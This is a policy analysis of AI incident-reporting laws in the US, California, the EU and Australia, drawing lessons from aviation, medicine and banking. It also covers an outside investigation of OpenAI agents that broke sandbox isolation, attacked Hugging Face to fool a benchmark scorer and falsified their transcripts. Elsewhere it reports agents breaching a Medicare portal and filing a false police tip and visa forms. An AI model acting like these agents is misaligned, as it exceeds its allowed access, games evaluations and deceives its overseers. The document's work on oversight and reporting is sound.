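Under New York's deadline, Australia would have heard 7 to 37 days sooner. California's 15-day deadline would have made no difference if OpenAI detected the breach on or after 26 August, since it gave notice on 10 September. No deadline would have shortened the period before detection, which lasted between 44 and 74 of the 84 days.

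Even these figures make the laws look better than they are. The state definition of a critical safety incident wouldn't cover the breach, since nobody was hurt and the agent doesn't appear to have deceived OpenAI. Moran's definition would cover it if the Commerce Secretary had designated the model. But his bill would send the report to the US government, while SB 53 sends reports to California's government and the Code sends them to the EU, so Australia would have had to wait for one of them to pass the news on.

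Anthropic was also slow to detect one of its own incidents. On 18 July, one of its models submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic's notice would have missed New York's deadline by six days and Moran's by two, but met California's.

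The order in which Anthropic searched its records helps explain the delay. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it began reviewing transcripts in July. It started with cybersecurity tests in which the model was supposed to have no internet access, and only later extended the search to tests in which the model was deliberately given access. The murder tip came from a test on randomly selected websites.

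A legislature that wanted faster notice could therefore do more by requiring prompt review of agents' activity than by shortening the reporting deadline. If OpenAI had been required to check the records of every agent with internet access within 14 days, and the check had worked, it would have found the Medicare breach by 2 July. Such a rule would be expensive, because agents produce so many transcripts that other models would have to do most of the reading. It would also need a way to test the quality of the reviews, which a reporting deadline doesn't.

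### What the report must say

California's form has four fields: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Moran's bill would require more, though only "as applicable and to the extent known". An official deciding whether to warn anyone, or whether other developers had the same problem, would want to know at least the following.

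| What the official needs | California's form (in force) | Moran's bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | No field | No field |
| Safeguards active at the time | No field | Any known or suspected safeguard failure |
| Instructions given to the model | No field | Only as "other relevant causal or contextual information" |
| Logs preserved | No field | No field |
| Time from event to detection | Date of the event only | Date of discovery only |
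| Parties affected | No field | Only as implications for national security or public safety |
| Whether the harm continues | No field | Mitigation steps, in supplemental reports |

A developer could include all of this in its description of the incident, but one reluctant to share details could comply with California's law in three sentences.

Neither text requires both of the dates in the table. California officials would learn when the incident happened but not when the developer discovered it, so they couldn't tell from the form whether the developer had met the 15-day deadline. Under Moran's bill, officials would learn the date of discovery, but could work out how long the incident went unnoticed only if the description mentioned when it happened. Adding the missing date would take developers almost no effort, and over a few years the gap between the two dates would show which companies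 were watching their models closely.

The instructions given to the agent matter too, because the same conduct can have different causes. If an agent breaks into a portal because a user told it to, the developer's safeguards against misuse have failed. If the user asked only for spending statistics and the agent broke in to get them, as in the Medicare case, the problem lies in how the model pursues ordinary tasks, and it could recur with any user. Federal guidance from October 2026 makes this distinction by defining a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, and by excluding actions directed by an attacker, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains.

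NIST published that guidance, a list of ten voluntary practices, on 16 October, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. It goes much further than either text in the table. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, says it calls on developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. Developers should also preserve the model's weights and the test environment to the extent that investigators need them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.)

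Preserving evidence is especially important with AI models because they can behave differently under similar conditions. An investigator who reruns the Medicare task may see the agent accept the refusal and stop. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop whose participants raised this difficulty and recommended common formats for incident reports. Without one, an official comparing reports from several companies may not be able to tell whether they describe the same problem.

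The EU Code comes closest to requiring what an official needs. Its reports must include a root-cause analysis, the chain of events, any patterns the developer has found in monitoring the model after release, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. The Code can require this much detail because it gives developers until 60 days after the incident is resolved to complete the report. Developers must keep their documentation for at least five years.

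### Who receives the report

In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can file reports through the same mechanism, so a company whose systems were attacked by an agent could report the attack, but the office does not have to review those reports. The office and the state's attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include foreign governments or the victim of an incident.

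Reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The public can instead expect an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information, which the office must produce from 1 January 2027 and send to the legislature and the governor. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If developers file only two or three reports a year, the office will find it hard to describe them usefully without revealing who filed them.

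Moran's bill would also exempt reports from federal, state and local public-records requests. The Commerce Secretary could share them with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, which would have to observe the same limits on their use. Within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to inform ten members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and six committee chairs. They would receive supplemental reports within 30 days. The list does not include the ranking members, who lead the minority party on those committees.

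Neither SB 53 nor Moran's bill requires the developer to tell the people its model has harmed. Those people may need to hear first, because they have systems to patch and may hold evidence that nobody else has. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the log on the receiving system is better evidence than the agent's account of itself, because agents have sometimes weakened their own monitors. But an organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had none left from the day of the incident by the time OpenAI or Anthropic got in touch. His company sells incident response, but his argument holds for any victim that routinely deletes its logs.

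Another developer that runs agents in a similar sandbox would want to know which flaw let the agent out and how to fix it. It wouldn't need to know whose agent it was, what the reporting company's lawyers think or which customers were affected. A government needs most of that information to follow up. Two versions of each report would meet both needs. The authorities would get a full, confidential version, and other developers would get a technical version without names after the owner of the flawed software has had time to fix it. SB 53 provides only the annual summary, which could reach other developers a year after the incident. Under the October guidance, developers would voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

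The contents of a report also affect how freely a company will write it. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. Confidentiality alone doesn't solve this, because a court can order a company to hand over a document that the public can't see. Moran's ban on using a report against the company that filed it would help, and it also covers material created solely to prepare the report. SB 53's reporting provisions contain no such rule, so a California lawyer would have good reason to advise a client to include little detail in the "short and plain statement".

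### Australia's review

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach in September and set up an urgent review. His government objected to how OpenAI had notified it, as well as to the delay. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said notices should be timely, complete and properly addressed, and that OpenAI's had not met those requirements. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the company had written to a low-level public inbox. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the message arrived.

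OpenAI doesn't appear to have broken any Australian law, and the Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was still voluntary.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Albanese said they included requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, says only that the government will consider this requirement. It also lists five other obligations under consideration, including a duty to allow independent assessments of models. A new regulator would evaluate models itself and could impose significant penalties. Officials will also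 consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, so none of this binds OpenAI yet. The length of the reporting period is undecided. National AI standards, due by the end of 2026, are supposed to specify how a company should notify the government. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which gives developers a reason to report known breaches quickly but no added reason to look for them.

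### The White House statement of October 2026

President Trump established the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force's first public action concerned Anthropic.

According to Hoefer, Anthropic was testing a model on a dummy copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted the real form. Between May and August the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic discovered these and other incidents in late September and reported them to the government on 8 and 9 October.

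On 9 October, the Federal Trade Commission's director of public affairs posted the task force's response. AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and this process "is not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). As written, this demands far more than any of the laws, because it sets no threshold of harm and allows no time to prepare a report.

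The task force's statement almost certainly created no legal duty. A task force can't make a binding rule by issuing a statement, and no general federal statute required AI developers to report such incidents. The statement named no penalty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Anadolu Agency's summary of an Axios report, notes that it was unclear how anyone would monitor compliance. The task force's later conduct also suggests that reporting was not yet mandatory. Its first formal meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Two days later, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

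The statement still puts some pressure on developers. A developer that ignored it would be defying officials, including the head of an agency that can investigate companies for misleading the public. The developer might also have less influence over the rules that the task force is due to recommend in February 2027. But this pressure depends on who holds office and how much they care, and a company can't know in advance which incidents will anger them.

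California's law could indirectly make a federal reporting standard enforceable. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose the substitute and then failed to follow it would violate California law. The October guidance probably doesn't qualify, because it lets developers decide whether to share anything with NIST. A later federal standard might, and Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of designing the reporting process, was still working on one in November, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

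By then the administration had begun to favour incentives over threats. At the same November meeting, members of the task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage companies to report serious ones. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, in Shorouk News, reports this advice, citing Bloomberg's account from an unnamed official. Agencies can relax their own enforcement, but they can't stop private plaintiffs from suing, so a company's lawyers would still have reason to worry about a candid report.

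## What reporting duties have achieved in other industries

Incident-reporting laws for frontier AI are too new to have a track record, so the evidence on whether they work comes from older reporting systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, reviews nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

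### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break a reporting system down into seven choices. The table shows these choices for NASA's aviation reporting system and California's SB 53.

| Design choice | Options | NASA's aviation system | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Learning | Some of each |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others, to companies or governments | Mostly aviation workers, to an agency that doesn't regulate them | Developers, to the Office of Emergency Services |
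| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mainly events short of harm | Mainly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with names removed | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, a public database and studies | Sharing with other agencies, and an annual summary |

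In the row on how far a risk has developed, an unpatched hole in a sandbox, for example, is a hazard. It becomes a situation when a developer runs a hacking agent inside the sandbox. If the agent gets out, the event is a near miss if it does no damage and a harm event if it damages somebody's server.

Learning from incidents and holding people accountable for them call for different reporting systems. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will keep quiet, but a regulator that promises never to fine anyone loses a way to deter carelessness. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, in which companies report severe harm. Systems for reporting near misses tend to be voluntary, and the most admired one is run by an agency with no power to punish anyone.

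Near misses are useful partly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. A rule that covered only major harm would have missed more than 99% of these incidents. Most of California's reporting categories are similarly limited to major harm.

AI already has public incident databases, but civil-society groups are among the main contributors, and the entries often lack the detail engineers would need. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond such independent databases.

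Wei and Heim picked industries that already had robust reporting regimes, and they did not weigh the drawbacks of reporting against its benefits. Their study is therefore more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether to have one.

### How aviation collects near misses

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. United shared the warning only within the company, according to a timeline in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The following spring, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme, and within months it arranged for NASA to receive the reports. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association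 AOPA.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics or anyone else can describe an event on a form with a separate strip for their name. Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a dated receipt, removes identifying details from the report and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever can fix it, but can't order them to do so.

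FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an official circular, promises that the FAA will not ask NASA for the reports or use them in enforcement. Crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still make a finding against the reporter. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

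- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have done.

The "should have" standard in aviation's penalty waiver would be worth copying for AI. The waiver doesn't protect people who report late because they missed something they should have noticed, whereas the AI reporting deadlines run only from discovery. A law could likewise protect AI developers from penalties only if they reported within a set time of when competent monitoring would have caught the event.

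NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. That growth is little evidence of how safe flying is, because the number of reports also depends on the number of flights. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic had grounded flights (NASA, 2021).

Alerts are a better measure of learning, because each one means that NASA's analysts thought somebody should act. By the end of 2023, NASA had issued 7,436 alerts from 2,068,784 reports. Its breakdown by subject implies about one alert for every 600 reports from 2014 to 2023, compared with one for every 190 before that. The rate may have fallen because more people now report hazards that NASA already knows about, or because there are fewer new hazards to find.

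Some alerts clearly led to fixes. In 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one. The same year, the FAA found that pilots and controllers had charts showing different versions of a holding pattern, and said it would correct them. It is much harder to say how many accidents such fixes have prevented, because there is no record of accidents that didn't happen.

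### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter route ran beneath the approach to a runway. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the maximum recommended altitude of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a landing plane, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no regulatory power.

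The FAA had plenty of warning. Investigators found 15,214 close-proximity events between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. According to FlightGlobal, Homendy said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time". FAA flight data, which don't depend on voluntary reports, also included 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025.

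The FAA mostly reviewed such events one at a time and asked whether anybody had broken a rule. An NTSB official, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, said that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The FAA's own rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but Homendy found no evidence that anyone had done one at the airport. The NTSB included the failure to review available data in its finding of probable cause. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA had not acted on recommendations from local controllers who were worried about the route.

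About six weeks after the crash, the FAA removed the relevant section of the route from its charts. It already had enough reports to do so years earlier.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from an AI developer, but the FAA reviewed reports too, so that duty alone wouldn't prevent a similar failure. An official reading about one agent that escaped a sandbox may reasonably conclude that the developer has handled it. The official would need to compare reports to notice, say, that agents at three companies had escaped through the same kind of software. A legislature could require the agency that receives reports to search for such patterns and publish its response to each one.

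### Copying the aviation model

The Federal Railroad Administration tried to reproduce aviation's success with a close-call system that also relies on NASA to handle confidential reports. Having a trusted recipient was not enough to persuade most companies to take part. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and Wei and Heim note that some withdrew because they thought the system ineffective.

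Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary systems would suit AI either. Competing developers have been reluctant to share technical details of their models. The FAA runs another of its voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. It also works closely with airlines, and an equally close relationship with AI companies could raise fears that the companies had captured their regulator.

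Anonymity would also be harder to protect in frontier AI than in aviation. NASA once estimated that US aviation had about 850,000 potential reporters, so removing a pilot's name and flight number usually hides who filed. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a report that an agent escaped during a particular hacking benchmark might identify the company even with every name removed. Individual engineers would be harder to identify than their employers, but a company that wanted to share a failure would have to rely on legal protection instead of anonymity.

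NASA's analysts also have more to draw on than an AI analyst would. They can phone the pilot and use decades of research into fatigue, memory, time pressure and other causes of human error. Wei and Heim found no consensus on how to classify or investigate AI incidents. An investigator can ask a model why it broke into a server, but the answer may not describe what caused the behaviour. If the model hid some of its actions, an engineer could send an honest report that left out the most important part. Confidentiality encourages people to disclose what they know, so it would not bring out facts that are only in the logs.

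Aviation's waiver would need adapting for the same reason. It covers inadvertent violations, but a model may circumvent a safeguard in a series of steps that look deliberate. For the waiver to be useful, a law would have to base it on whether the developer's staff acted deliberately.

Lessons from AI incidents may also become outdated sooner than those from aviation. Once an airport has moved a painted "X", the repair lasts. Wei and Heim note that developers can often patch security flaws but may find unsafe model behaviour harder to fix in the model itself. A developer might block one way an agent cheats on a task, then find that its next model cheats in another way. Reports would need to identify the model version so that officials could tell whether an old warning still applied.

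### Compulsory reports in nuclear power and medicine

The nuclear industry has separate reporting systems for facilities with different kinds of problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs three, for power plants, fuel-cycle facilities and research reactors, according to the full version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Some nuclear systems also appear to accept reports of hazards before any incident has occurred. AI regulators could similarly have separate systems for agents under test, models that developers use internally and products on sale. A failed sandbox matters most to other companies that run tests, while a hospital needs to know about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The comparison is limited because a reactor may run for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months.

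Across the nine industries, national and international systems tend to concentrate on incidents that are severe, that signal greater risks, or that a whole industry can learn from. Local or company systems handle the rest. This division supports reserving a fast government channel for a small number of AI incidents and leaving most product complaints with the companies.

Medical device reporting in the United States suggests that a legal duty can produce far more reports than voluntary reporting does. The Food and Drug Administration receives reports on medical products through MedWatch. One analysis cited by Wei and Heim estimates that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the central database. The estimate doesn't show what share of harmful events the reports capture, because manufacturers may never hear about some of them.

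Healthcare workers can know about failures that a manufacturer doesn't, but fear of litigation discourages some of them from reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected the reports from disclosure in court. What they would actually do may differ, but their answer fits the worry that AI companies' lawyers have about candid reports.

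Consumers rarely tell the government about faulty products. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem reported it to a retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. A government that relied on people to report harm from chatbots would therefore miss much of what the companies know.

Comparing several independent sources can show how many incidents each one misses. One study estimated that FAA systems captured 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

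AI regulators could use the same kind of overlap. Suppose victims of intrusions by AI agents send California 20 reports, and developers have already reported 15 of those intrusions. Developers are then probably reporting about three-quarters of the intrusions that victims notice. California doesn't have to review the public's reports, so it could easily miss this check on developers. The method wouldn't help with incidents that have no outside victim.

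Governments can collect incident reports from more sources without adding more forms. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of events as different as pollution and railway accidents and passes each to the right agency. In cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. An AI developer that must notify several governments about one incident would benefit from a single form.

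### Bank reports and the cost of volume

US banks and other financial institutions file two main kinds of report under the Bank Secrecy Act. They file a currency transaction report automatically when anyone moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and a suspicious activity report when they judge that a transaction might indicate money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, collects both and gives law enforcement agencies access.

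Financial institutions filed about 167 million reports of cash transactions over $10,000 in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

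Suspicious activity reports may be more useful, but the share that helps an investigation is unknown. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use these reports or whether the reports affect their cases. An earlier GAO survey of six federal agencies found that more than 72% of staff had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Investigators can find the database valuable even if they never open most of the reports in it.

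The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the regime, compares 28.7 million Bank Secrecy Act reports of all kinds with 5,957 arrests they may have aided, a rate of 0.02%. Arrests are a narrow measure, since a report can also help to trace money or rule out a suspect. Cato's stronger argument is that if reports mostly help after investigators have already noticed a crime, investigators could get the same records with a warrant.

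For AI, the equivalent would be to require developers to preserve their logs and hand them over on request. That could work when an agent attacks a company and the company notices, but not when an agent escapes and only the developer can see it, because officials wouldn't know to ask for the logs.

Legislators writing AI laws can learn from the cash threshold for bank reports. As computing gets cheaper, companies far from the frontier may cross the fixed computing thresholds in these laws. Requiring regular review of the thresholds would reduce this risk. However, a bank has little reason to hide a suspicious payment because it is reporting what its customers did, whereas an AI developer reports its own failures.

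Too many weak warnings can also make people less responsive to strong ones. Air traffic controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft may be on a collision course, and research cited by Homendy estimated that 81% to 87% of these alerts were nuisances. At Reagan National, the alert was the same no matter how serious the conflict was, and controllers said they heard it often. The NTSB recommended alerts that indicate severity. A regulator that received thousands of reports of models attempting to cheat on tests would need a similar way to indicate severity, such as a field on the report form that separates attempts from actual breaches.

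### Fewer harms, or only more reports

The best evidence that a reporting duty reduced harm comes from data breaches. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Complaints are an imperfect count of thefts, but they measure harm to consumers rather than the number of reports companies filed.

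Wei and Heim suggest that the duty may have deterred companies from unsafe practices. If so, the benefit came from accountability. Companies may have improved their security to avoid reporting a breach to an official who could act against them. Such a law could reduce harm even if no other company learned anything from the reports.

The wording of the laws mattered too. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Data-breach complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Carmakers have also exploited unclear federal rules about which safety-defect documents they had to hand over, by denying that the defects existed or were related to safety. One later voluntarily recalled vehicles for the problem regulators had identified. California's exemption for model-weight thefts that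 cause no injuries could create a gap like the one for encrypted data.

If accountability produced the fall in identity theft, then Representative Moran's ban on using AI developers' reports against them might weaken their incentive to prevent incidents, though it would encourage candour. Aviation largely avoids this trade-off by requiring airlines to report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, while letting individuals report mistakes separately to NASA with limited immunity.

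AI has the beginnings of an arrangement like aviation's. States require reports of the most serious incidents, and the October 2026 federal guidance asks developers to share near misses with NIST. Like NASA, NIST doesn't regulate the companies that would report to it. But guidance can't stop the Federal Trade Commission, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from using what a developer discloses. In aviation, a federal regulation bars the FAA from using reports made to NASA in enforcement.

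## Investigating an incident inside the company

A government can learn from an early incident report that an AI agent broke into somebody's servers, but rarely why. Finding the cause requires an investigation, and the developer holds most of the evidence. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine some of the evidence after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms:

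- They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.
- They would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.
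- The period in scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.
- They could request data and interview researchers, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They couldn't query the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
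- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.
- OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The resulting 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, and that METR and Redwood's work informed OpenAI's analysis. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Because OpenAI supplied the investigators' data and drew on their work, agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations would be.

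### What the investigators found

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal system. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board around that time, more than 90% joined in.

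Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Many agents also had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, because the flaw they had to exploit gave no route to the answer. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs have this problem.

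The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. A company that believed the first account might have secured its answers better, but that would have done little about agents that already had the answers and wanted to hide how they got them.

The agents often wrote in their chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces as it works) that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

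### Checking that the evidence was complete

The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts recording each agent's reasoning, its commands and the computer's responses. OpenAI initially selected about 80 transcripts and then added about 200.

To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the agent responsible for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then provided a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact command that had sent them and six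 more to a likely author.

This test would be useful in any investigation where the developer chooses the evidence. It uses one set of records to measure the gaps in another, so the investigator doesn't have to take the developer's word that nothing is missing. It also changed the findings. The investigators didn't learn that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts until the third visit, when they had the fuller set of records. They would have missed this under the original plan for a single two-day visit.

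Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), far more than three people could read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI assistants. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The assistants once overlooked a large amount of data and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

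Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The counts of messages are therefore more reliable than the claims about how often agents meant to deceive people, which depend more on the model's judgement. An investigator could reduce this problem by having another company's model reread a sample of the transcripts.

### When the logs are false

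At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained clear evidence of falsification. They showed either a different command from the one the computer had run or output that the command had not produced. All the examples were small tests and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same false entries.

The true share may be higher, because the automated search missed some cases that the investigators knew about, and more careful falsifications would be harder to find. The investigators saw no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript by 13 July. After that date, agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems, and they could probably have altered the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that agents had changed the board in an important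 way, but they think this unlikely because earlier attempts to delete messages had failed.

Evidence also disappeared for ordinary reasons. OpenAI replaced the shared system on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board. The agents' software environments sometimes reset and wiped the record of their recent activity, and some transcripts stopped early. The investigators estimate that their final set captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

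An investigator therefore needs to check an agent's transcript, which the agent may have been able to edit, against records it had no power to change, such as the network provider's logs or the victim's. Hugging Face's own analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If the victim's log shows an intrusion while the transcript shows the agent waiting, one of the records is wrong.

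The agents did little to disguise their chains of thought, which gave the investigators their best evidence about motive. This was lucky, because the agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. Agents that expected someone to read it might write something else.

The falsified entries also strengthen the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI, which is one element of the state reporting test. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) say in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting.

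### How independent was it?

OpenAI called the work an "independent investigation". Critics rejected the description because OpenAI had chosen the period it covered, agreed on the questions, supplied the evidence and kept the right to remove material. OpenAI would also decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident.

The investigators partly concede the last point. They write that they worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this worry influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

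The investigators' report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it discloses, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One disclosed redaction removed details of how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so they paraphrased others. The statement is useful because it would have exposed an important deletion that OpenAI refused to acknowledge. But it covers only the material the investigators saw, which OpenAI also controlled.

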